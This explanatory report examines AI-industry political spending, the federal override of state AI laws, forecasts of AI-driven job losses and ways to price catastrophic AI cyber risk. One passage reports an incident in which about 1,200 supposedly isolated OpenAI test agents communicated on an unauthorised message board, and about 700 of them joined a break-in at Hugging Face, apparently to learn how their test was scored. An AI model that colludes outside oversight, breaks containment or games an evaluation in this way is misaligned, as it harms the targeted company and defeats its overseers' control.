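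Leading the Future became cautious after the summer. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In that state, Annie Andrews attacked her opponent, Graham, over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

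Those defeats are better evidence that AI money can hurt a candidate once opponents make an issue of it than that voters want laws like SB 53. Democrats did well generally that night, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network supported them. Many voters were also angry about data centres being built near them, which a safety framework doesn't address.

### Where pre-emption stands

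The investors' main goal is a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. After the proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would override state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

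States would give up much less under a three-year override than under a ten-year one, but three years may still be too long if the technology moves as fast as some investors expect. An override that began in 2027 would last until 2030, after the period in which Jensen thought machines would be able to compete with people on most tasks.

State politicians of both parties oppose giving up their power to regulate AI. The Daily Upside reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against curbs on state AI laws, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his own proposals, "We have a right to do this." Lawmakers in Washington had become more willing to regulate AI by September, but in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) saw no quick way forward. Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far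 from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, and New York had opened registration for the companies its act will cover. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January. They could offer the industry a single national law in return for stricter safety rules than a16z wants, but Trump could veto such a law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

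## How much job loss to expect, and how soon

The state laws that a16z opposes deal with catastrophic accidents and would not help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Investors disagree about whether governments need to prepare for millions of such job losses. Much of the argument appears in two research notes published two days apart in February 2026.

### From layoffs to a crash

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional memo from June 2028, when the American economy is in crisis because AI works so well. Citrini, a small firm that writes about investment themes, posted it on 22 February and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The crisis develops in four steps:

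1. Companies find that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can do much of their office work. They lay off staff and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. The people who lost their jobs spend less. So do many who still have jobs, because they fear being next.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue. They protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI, which has become better and cheaper in the meantime.
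4. Borrowers fall behind on their loans, lenders become cautious, and spending falls again.

Ordinary recessions tend to end themselves. Builders who have put up too many houses stop building, interest rates fall, and construction picks up again. Citrini thinks a recession caused by AI would not correct itself this way, because weak sales would give companies more reason to buy AI, and they could afford it even in a slump. In its hypothetical example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million.

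The first loans to fail are those that paid for buyouts of software companies. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had assumed that customers would renew their subscriptions every year. But a customer that cuts 15% of its staff needs 15% fewer subscriptions, and some customers use AI to build their own software. Life insurers own much of this debt, so the losses threaten ordinary households' savings.

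Job losses next put mortgages at risk. A bank makes a sound loan to a product manager who earns $180,000 a year. Her profession then collapses, and she loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. If she owed $600,000 over 30 years at 6.5% interest, her payments would come to about $45,500 a year, more than her new income.

Citrini's estimate of the damage to spending looks high. Citrini assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without) by 3% to 4%. By its own figures, white-collar workers do about 75% of that spending, so if 2% of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. To reach 3% or 4%, the layoffs would have to hit people who earn far more than the average office worker, or frighten many others into saving. Citrini assumes both, but frightened people may start spending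 again if the layoffs slow down.

In the memo, Congress argues about a tax on AI computing while unemployment climbs. Alap Shah, chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management, supplied the idea for the piece. He said in a television interview on 24 February that governments should consider a similar measure, a tax on windfall gains from AI (Taipei Times, 2026). He thought that without such a tax, rising unemployment would reduce consumption.

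The job losses he described in the interview were much smaller than those in the memo. He said 5% of white-collar workers could lose their jobs within 18 months. If white-collar workers hold half of all American jobs, as Citrini says, that is about four million people. If none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from about 4.3% at the time to nearly 7%.

### A sell-off with several causes

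On the Monday after Citrini's post, a fund that tracks software shares fell 4.8%. DoorDash, American Express, Blackstone and KKR, all named in the post, each fell at least 6%, according to a news report quoted in MishTalk's *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the week's fall as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

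Other news had also unsettled investors. Anthropic wrote that day that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and IBM's shares fell 13%, their worst day since 2000. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters, warned that software companies could go bankrupt. The software fund had already lost about a third of its value since September. The sell-off is good evidence that investors were nervous about software companies, but very little evidence about whether unemployment will reach 10%.

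Chipmakers' shares rose the next day, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix each gained more than 2.5%. This benefited Shah, who had bet against companies he expected AI to disrupt and owned "a lot of semiconductors". He said the reaction was larger than he had expected.

### Citadel Securities' reply

Citadel Securities (2026) answered on 24 February. The firm is a market maker, meaning it stands ready to buy and sell securities and earns the small gap between the two prices. Its strategist Frank Flight mocked the idea that anyone could foresee mass unemployment in 2028 when economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead.

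Flight argued that companies won't necessarily adopt AI faster and faster, even if it improves itself at an accelerating rate. In survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of people who used AI for work every day looked stable. New technologies tend to spread slowly while they are expensive and unfamiliar, then quickly, then slowly again once the companies that gain most already have them. Job adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, although writing software is one of the things AI does best.

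He also expected computing costs to limit how many people AI replaces. If companies tried to automate millions of office jobs at once, they would need far more computing power than they use now. The price of computing would rise, and a person would be cheaper for some tasks. Citrini, by contrast, assumes AI will be much cheaper than the people it replaces. In its memo, an AI agent does the product manager's job for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, compared with her salary of $180,000.

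*The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) returned to the cost of AI in April. An agent repeatedly reprocesses what it has already read and done, so a task ten times as long can need much more than ten times the computing. By the middle of that month, Uber's chief technology officer had said that he had already used up the AI budget he thought he would need.

However, the price of AI per token has fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2.50 for GPT-4o about 18 months later. An employer's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the price falls by 90% but a more capable agent uses 20 times as many tokens, the bill doubles. Whether AI comes to cost less than a salary therefore depends on whether prices fall faster than token use grows.

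Flight's last argument is that if AI cuts costs, either prices fall and customers can buy more, or profits rise and owners can spend or invest more. He also says measured output cannot rise while total spending collapses, because the two are equal by definition in national accounts. This is a good objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates through the real economy. But it does not rule out a slump in consumer spending, because spending on data centres could make up the difference. Output could also fall along with spending, since companies that can't sell their products make fewer of them, and in Citrini's story the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

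In Citrini's imaginary company, staff lose $30 million in wages. AI suppliers receive $15 million of that, and the company's owners or customers receive the rest. If the staff would have spent $27 million of it, the new recipients must spend or invest at least 90 cents of each dollar to keep total spending from falling.

Flight listed five conditions for AI to cause a lasting slump in demand: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, very little new investment, and no limit on computing power. That list is too demanding. In America's worst slump in decades, unemployment peaked at 10% in 2009. AI could do similar damage long before it replaced nearly everyone, though a slump lasting many years would probably need more of Flight's conditions.

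### Does AI replace workers or make them worth hiring?

Citrini and Flight disagree most about the first step, in which companies replace large numbers of office workers with AI. They disagree less about what would follow. Flight accepts that wages' share of national income could collapse if companies could replace nearly all their workers at a stable cost, but he doesn't think they will be able to.

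Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how strongly companies shift from workers to AI when AI becomes cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads companies to use about 20% more AI per worker, and workers' share of total costs falls. With an elasticity below 1, cheaper AI increases workers' share. Nobody has a reliable estimate for the AI agents of 2026, let alone those of 2028.

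Jobs can increase even with a falling share if customers buy enough extra output. Flight cites the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led England to burn more coal. Suppose AI lets each software engineer do twice as much, and the price of software halves. If customers then buy three times as much software, companies need 50% more engineers, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, companies need 25% fewer.

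In April, Flight's figures seemed to show that demand was growing fast enough. He compared American job adverts with those of May 2025:

| Field | Change in job adverts |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | +18% |
| Accountancy | +18% |
| Customer service | +9% |
| Banking and finance | +9% |
| Law | −4% |
| All fields | −4% |

He included the other fields because a critic had suggested companies were hiring engineers only to install AI that would later replace people. Rising demand for accountants is harder to explain that way.

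Flight also used software to analyze 9,646 transcripts of calls in which S&P 500 executives discussed results with investors. By its classification, 43% of companies described AI as helping their workers and 5% as replacing them. This is weak evidence, because executives know their employees can listen to these calls. Mentions of hiring and talent also fell over the years he studied, from 42% of calls to 35%.

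The two sides also disagree about how well history predicts AI's effect on jobs. Flight looked at seven earlier technologies and found that the industries that adopted them gained a larger share of jobs on average. Citrini accepts that technology has created more jobs than it destroyed for two centuries, but points out that every new job needed a person to do it. A bank clerk who lost her job to a computer could retrain as a programmer, a job the computer couldn't do. AI might be able to do the new jobs too, which makes the seven earlier cases less reassuring.

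### Bridgewater's low figures and its high one

Bridgewater's research from June 2026 is closer to Flight's view, at least for the short term. The adoption figures Jensen used came from a Census Bureau survey. Under 20% of firms used AI, and over 90% of those saw no effect on employment, so fewer than 2% of all firms reported any effect. Of those, more had added staff than cut it. But the survey counts firms rather than workers, so a bank that cuts 20,000 jobs counts the same as a bakery that hires an assistant.

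Jensen also ranked economic sectors by how vulnerable their revenues were to AI. The most vulnerable fifth employed only about 15% of American workers. But workers can lose their jobs even in a sector whose revenues are secure. If AI takes over hospital billing, for example, patients will still need hospitals, but the clerks may have to look for other work.

His forecast covered only 2026 and depended on a healthy economy. He noted that companies have often waited for a downturn before using new technology to manage with fewer people, and that sales were growing in more than 80% of sectors. He warned that a longer or wider conflict in Iran, or pressure on companies to recover the cost of their AI investments, could change the outlook.

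In September 2026, Bar Dea put labour dislocation at 18%. This seems to clash with his own firm's forecast, three months earlier, of modest job losses. But it is unclear whom he counted as dislocated, over how many years, and how he arrived at the number. If 18% of American workers lost their jobs for good, that would be about 29 million people. If the figure includes everyone who loses a job and finds another, it is much less alarming, because American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year, roughly one worker in eight.

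The two forecasts are consistent if Bar Dea expected the 18% to build up over several years, after more data centres have opened and AI is easier to get, but not if he expected it by the end of 2026. If he meant that 18% of all workers would permanently lose their jobs, the losses would have to spread well beyond the sectors Jensen considered most vulnerable, which employ only about 15% of workers.

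Anthropic outlined three possible levels of disruption that same month. Jassem (2026) writes in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that the losses could reach a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. That would be about 10% of all jobs if white-collar workers hold half of them. Bar Dea's 18% would be nearly twice that share if it refers to permanent losses across the workforce, but slightly below Jassem's one in five if it refers only to office workers over the same period. A government could not plan unemployment benefits around the 18% figure without knowing which of these it measures.

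### What the newest data show

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimated that by November 2026 the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

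Most of the gap comes from people companies never hired, rather than from layoffs. A company that stops replacing accountants who retire can shrink its accounting department for years without dismissing anyone. Shah also said in February that Chinese companies that automate increasingly choose not to hire. Slow hiring causes harm more gradually than the layoffs Citrini describes, because nobody suddenly loses a salary, but it is very hard on graduates looking for a first job.

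The 1.5 million figure is an estimate of how many jobs are missing, and is much weaker evidence of why they are missing. It assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. Companies hired unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap, and many then decided they had too many employees. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5%, which made expansion more expensive.

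The timing also counts against AI as the original cause of the office job losses. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that core office sectors have been losing jobs since late 2022. It attributes the losses to companies correcting their pandemic hiring and streamlining their work, as well as to automation. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and early chatbots could not do a whole office job. AI is a more plausible reason for the decline to continue into 2026, when the economy was growing strongly and four or five years had passed since the pandemic hiring.

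A better way to isolate AI's effect is to compare jobs in which people use it heavily with jobs in which they don't use it. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, did this for Apollo, a large investment firm, using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. They followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and checked whether pay and employment changed differently after 2023 in occupations heavily exposed to AI. This removes the effect of anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a general rise in prices.

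Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7%. They put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, and they found no significant effect for top earners.

Citrini's scenario depends on high earners losing their incomes first, because they do so much of the spending. If Edlich and Slok are right, AI has so far hurt people who spend much less, which makes a collapse in demand less likely and inequality worse. Their data have limits too. Claude is only one of several popular AI models, and higher interest rates may have hit some of the exposed occupations harder than others. The data also end in 2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026.

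The most recent job adverts undermine Flight's optimism. Bain's *Global Job Market Trends* (2026) shows that adverts in the third quarter were lower than a year earlier in seven of ten major countries, eight of ten industries and nine of ten types of work, while adverts for AI-related jobs rose. Between June 2025 and June 2026, adverts fell by 37% in research, design and development but only 7% in engineering. Engineers were still doing better than most, as Flight would expect, but falling demand across nearly every type of work looks much less like what Jevons saw with coal. Bain's figures cover several countries and Flight's only the United States, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Fewer adverts also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, since companies can advertise less because fewer people are quitting.

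So far, AI appears to be slowing hiring and holding down some people's pay, but Citrini's loop of mass layoffs and falling demand has not started. That fits Jensen's forecast for 2026 but gives little indication of what will happen in 2028.

### What job loss would do to a portfolio

Layoffs often benefit shareholders at first, because costs fall and profits rise. In Citrini's memo, shares go up until October 2026. A diversified investor loses later, when the people laid off spend less at the other companies in the portfolio and fall behind on their loans.

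Lost wages also reduce tax revenue. The US federal government collects roughly $14,000 a year in income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share, from a worker who earns $60,000. If the employer replaces her with a $20,000 AI service, it saves about $44,600, including its payroll tax. At the 21% corporate rate, that extra profit brings in about $9,400, plus whatever the AI supplier pays on its own profit. The government collects less just as she applies for unemployment benefits. It would collect less still if the employer used the savings to cut prices, although customers would then have more to spend elsewhere.

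Faster growth could make up for this, because an economy that produces much more can support more people who don't work, provided the government can tax the extra output. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines long-term scenarios that combine higher productivity, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital, and assesses how each would affect federal debt.

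Even an investor who was certain that AI would destroy millions of jobs wouldn't know whether to buy or sell bonds. In Jones's worst case, mass unemployment ruins public finances and bonds crash. In Citrini's scenario, investors expect weak spending, and the yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, so bond prices rise. Both could happen, one after the other, if investors first bought bonds for safety and later worried about the government's debt.

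Central banks may not be able to do much about job losses caused by AI. The Federal Reserve normally fights unemployment by cutting interest rates, which encourages people and companies to spend. Lisa Cook, one of its governors, warned in February 2026 that rate cuts might not reduce unemployment caused by AI without raising inflation. If an office no longer needs ten clerks, cheaper loans won't make it rehire them. Christopher Waller, another governor, thought Citrini had exaggerated the danger, and said of AI, "It's not going to replace us as human beings."

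Finally, angry voters could turn against the companies in a portfolio. In Citrini's memo, protesters block the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices for three weeks. In late 2025, Jensen had already named a populist backlash as a threat to the AI boom. An AI company could build everything it planned and still lose much of its profit if an angry Congress rushed through a new tax.

Ray Dalio's case for redistribution doesn't depend on mass unemployment. On a podcast in September 2025, he argued that AI and humanoid robots would benefit the top 1% to 10% far more than everyone else, Fortune reported. The distribution of share ownership supports his argument. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so they receive most of the gain when profits rise at the expense of wages. Even without job losses, inequality would widen if pay stalled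 while profits soared, and Edlich and Slok's findings suggest that this may have begun.

Competition could weaken Dalio's argument. If rival companies drive down the price of AI, much of the benefit will go to customers, and a cheap, reliable AI medical adviser would help a poor family more than a rich one. But low prices would do little for someone who has lost their income.

Flight thinks a collapse in demand is unlikely partly because he expects democratic governments to respond to severe job losses with taxes, spending and regulation. If politicians decide from forecasts like his that they needn't prepare, that response will come later and do less good.

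## Whether catastrophic risk can be measured and priced

Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check than forecasts of job losses. Economists can compare job forecasts with new employment figures every month, but a real danger may pass without doing any harm. Jones took his odds from AI developers, but Bridgewater has made its own estimate for one kind of disaster, a cyberattack. On 13 November, Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that the firm was managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year.

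### How Bridgewater counts attacks

Nobody keeps a complete public record of cyberattacks, partly because victims often don't disclose them. Attar and Habib compiled their own record from public disclosures, news coverage and company filings. They sorted the incidents by root cause and set up a system to track new ways to exploit software flaws.

The latest months in such a record always show too few attacks, since many victims haven't reported yet. Attar and Habib corrected for this using the typical reporting delays of different kinds of organisations in different countries. Suppose banks in one country usually disclose 40% of attacks within a month. If they have disclosed 20 attacks for October, the best estimate is 50. But if a new law or heavy news coverage has led them to disclose 80% within a month, the true number is 25, and the correction has doubled it to 50. Such an error would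 be largest in the most recent weeks, where the surge also appears. Security professionals had named the preceding month "Black October".

Attar and Habib found that the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI had both "skyrocketed". The share is less reliable than the number, because a fraudulent email or malicious program written by AI can look just like one written by a person. Investigators may be able to tell only if they find the attacker's records or an AI company reports the misuse. The share can therefore rise because more attackers use AI or because more investigators look for it. IBM's researchers found that 25% of data breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 involved AI-enabled attacks, up by more than half on the previous year, The Daily Upside reported.

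Two other findings rest on firmer evidence. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The number of zero-day exploits, which strike before a patch exists, has roughly doubled since the summer of 2026, when developers released the first open-source models capable of serious hacking. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer can't revoke a criminal's access.

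The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers has also fallen, from a month to 11 days. A patch for open-source software shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and AI helps them turn that knowledge into an attack. If attackers take the average 11 days, a company that takes 30 days to install a patch is exposed to attack for 19 of them.

An average like this can fall even if attackers aren't getting faster, because the recent data are incomplete. A flaw disclosed in early November and first used by attackers in January can't appear in a calculation made on 13 November. The newest flaws in the average are therefore only those that attackers used quickly, which makes it too low unless someone corrects for the missing cases. The CISA catalogue counts flaws rather than damage, so a flaw that shuts down a port counts the same as one that defaces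 a few blogs.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give trusted partners early access to their best hacking models so that the partners can repair important software before attackers can exploit its flaws. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a US executive order in June created voluntary safety tests and a clearinghouse, Golden Eagle, for sharing flaws found with AI. Attar and Habib think these efforts are falling behind, because attackers need to find only one serious flaw that defenders haven't fixed. They add that volunteers maintain much of the software the internet depends on, and that programmers are using AI to write millions of lines of new code that also has flaws.

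The idea that defenders must fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one makes sense for a break-in, but less so for an economic disaster. An attacker who gets into a bank still has to reach its payment systems, avoid detection and do damage that the bank can't quickly undo from its backups.

### Where one in three comes from

Attar and Habib present the one-in-three figure as an assumption for managing money, not as a result of their counts. The figure could not come from the counts alone, because they include only attacks that did not destabilise the economy. Using those attacks to estimate the chance of a much larger one requires an assumption about how quickly attacks become rarer as they become more costly. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

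| | Ten times the cost, 10 times rarer | Ten times the cost, 32 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year costing $1 billion or more | 30 | 30 |
| Attacks a year costing $10 billion or more | 3 | 0.94 |
| Attacks a year costing $100 billion or more | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Chance of at least one $100 billion attack in a year | 26% | 3% |

Both columns start with the same number of billion-dollar attacks. A few months of good data on ordinary attacks would not show which column was right.

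The odds also depend on what "economically destabilizing" means. NotPetya, a destructive Russian program, spread through companies around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, but the world economy kept growing. If the phrase covers any attack that makes share prices drop sharply for a week, one in three may be reasonable. If it means an attack that causes a recession, that figure looks very high. People could check the forecast if it set a threshold, such as an attack that reduces American output by 1% for a quarter, or roughly $80 billion.

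A sceptic can point out that no cyberattack has caused a recession in a large economy in about 30 years of widespread internet use. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one imaginary year in which it happens and one in which it doesn't. That gives 1 in 32, or about 3% a year. Continuum Economics' *Cyberattacks and AI Misinformation* similarly calls a major cyberattack "a tail risk" (unlikely but very damaging) over the following 12 to 18 months.

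Bridgewater's best answer is that most of those 30 years provide little evidence about a world in which anyone can download a capable hacking model. That is a good reason for an estimate above 3%, but it leaves only a few months of relevant experience, too little to distinguish 10% from 33%.

An investor may also have reason to act on a higher estimate of risk than it would defend scientifically. Attar and Habib warn that anyone who waits for clear evidence of damaging attacks on key infrastructure will be "too late in markets". Cheap protection can be worth buying even against a disaster that will probably not happen. Bridgewater also tells readers to assume that it has a significant financial interest in the investments it discusses.

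### How much a quiet year would prove

If the danger is the same every month, a one-in-three chance over a year works out at

1 − (2/3)^(1/12) ≈ 3.3% a month

If attacks keep growing exponentially, as Attar and Habib expect, the monthly danger would be lower than that at first and higher later.

Suppose a sceptic puts the annual chance at one in twenty, and a year passes without the event. Bridgewater's odds implied a 67% chance of that outcome, and the sceptic's implied 95%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecast over the other, is 0.67 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.7. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now put the chance that Bridgewater's is the better one at 41%. That chance would fall to 26% after three such years, and the odds against Bridgewater's forecast would reach ten to one after seven.

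A destabilising attack would be much more informative, because Bridgewater's forecast gave it nearly seven times the probability that the sceptic's did. But by the time one happened, it would be too late to prepare.

A better test would use smaller, more frequent events. Bridgewater and its critics could each forecast, for example, how many attacks in the next six months will cost more than $1 billion, or how many will close a large hospital group for a week. Bad forecasts would be a reason to trust a side less, though good ones would not prove it right about the largest attacks.

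### The Hugging Face break-in and the PHP flaws

Two events in 2026 offer some evidence about how a large attack might start. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

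OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". No criminal had ordered it, so counting criminal attacks would not have revealed the danger beforehand. The break-in is strong evidence that large groups of AI agents can cooperate to break into a real company, but much weaker evidence that they could damage an economy, since taking information about a test is far easier than shutting down a power grid. Attar and Habib do mention loss of containment as a risk of using powerful models for defence.

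The October flaws were in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers found the two critical flaws with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

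By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is encouraging because defenders found the flaws first and many website owners reacted quickly. But five days is less than half of Bridgewater's 11-day average, so it was too early to say the danger had passed.

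Both events make a severe attack easier to imagine and are a reason to raise the 3% estimate based on history alone. They do little to settle whether the right figure is one in twenty or one in three, because some near misses are likely at either level of risk.

### What interest rates can reveal

Market prices combine the views of millions of people who lose money when they are wrong, so they might be a better guide than one firm's estimate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People save because they expect to need the money later. They have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them far richer, and no reason if they expect it to kill them. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract lenders.

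In its simplest form, the relationship is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth in consumption. *ρ* is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, partly because they might die before then. *σ* is how willing they are to shift spending between years when interest rates change.

Chow and his colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have. Growth of 30% a year, their definition of transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. A bond that pays $1,000 after inflation in ten years is worth $820 today at 2% but only $67 at 31%, so bond prices would collapse if investors came to expect such growth.

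The risk of extinction raises interest rates through *ρ*. A 2% annual chance of extinction adds about two percentage points. Jones's odds, about 0.5% a year, would add only half a point even if they referred to extinction, and rates often move that much for ordinary reasons. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they can't show that investors consider extinction impossible.

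Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, economies tended to grow faster after periods of high real rates on inflation-linked government bonds. In the essay that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

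Expecting transformative AI may also not raise interest rates. If AI might make people much poorer as well as much richer, they may save more to protect themselves, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produced a drug that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, those who expected to be rich might still save a lot to buy it. Chow and his colleagues accept that valuable new products could weaken the effect of growth on rates, though not the effect of extinction risk.

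The latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying a bond at its current price. To test whether the movements could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with movements around 5,000 sets of random dates.

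Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the releases had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time in the 15-day window around the releases, and 13% of the time in the 30-day window. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13.

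This is the opposite of what Chow and his colleagues' theory predicts. Under a simple version of that theory, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start by believing the annual chance of extinction or utopia was nearly 3%, then lower that estimate as AI advanced. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

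Economists have offered several other explanations:

- **Unequal gains:** AI may enrich people who own shares while those who hold bonds expect lower wages and save more. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).
- **More saving by the rich:** wealthy households save a larger share of their money, so if AI makes them richer, they buy more bonds.
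- **Safer government debt:** faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the US government more likely to repay. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* makes this case.

The price of insurance against an American default barely changed around most of the releases, which counts against the third explanation. The bond manager PIMCO combines that explanation with another, suggesting that AI both improves the outlook for public finances and makes people save more as a precaution.

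Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download, to the analysis, for a total of 47 models. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models but rose by about the same amount around open ones, and the combined effect was close to zero. He suggests that investors may care about who will receive the gains from AI. It would be odd for similar open and closed models to move yields in opposite directions if the bond market were simply pricing the danger of extinction.

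Andrews and Farboodi have good evidence that investors in government bonds react to AI news. But the same reaction could come from fear, optimism or a change in who gets rich, so nobody can infer the odds of a catastrophe from it.

### Who could collect

An investor who thinks a disaster is likely would normally buy something that pays out if it happens. This doesn't work for extinction. A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worthless whether the chance is 1% or 50%, because nobody will be alive to pay or collect. Andrews and Farboodi point out that investors presumably don't value money that arrives after human extinction.

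An investor could still bet that other people will come to fear extinction. If that fear pushed up interest rates, bond prices would fall, and someone who had sold borrowed bonds could buy them back for less while markets were still open. But the bet pays only if opinion changes in time. Borrowing to spend more before the expected catastrophe is no safer, since the borrower will have to repay the loan if the world survives.

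A severe cyberattack is different, because most people and markets would survive it. Suppose an investor with $100 million in shares pays $1 million for options that cover any losses beyond the first 20% over the next year. If an attack causes shares to fall by 35%, the options pay $15 million. They are worth $5 million on average at Bridgewater's odds, well above their price, but only $750,000 at the sceptic's odds of one in twenty, which is less than they cost.

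The investor also needs the exchange to be open and the options seller to have the money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Stock Exchange stayed shut until the following Monday. An attack on the payment system could delay payouts just when people needed them.

Cyber catastrophe bonds come closest to a market price for such an attack. An insurer pays investors high interest, and they lose some or all of their money if its losses from cyberattacks exceed a set amount. If a bond pays nine percentage points more than a safe one and buyers lose everything once losses pass that amount, they break even when the chance of this happening is about 8% a year. Buyers presumably think the real chance is lower, since they want to profit. Unlike Bridgewater's forecast, such a bond has to define precisely what counts. But it measures the danger to one insurer, and many of the losses in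 an economic crisis would be uninsured.

### What insurers have stopped covering

Insurers price risk for a living, and since late 2025 many have been moving to exclude AI risks from coverage. That November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three AI exclusions for general liability insurance. General liability is the ordinary policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property.

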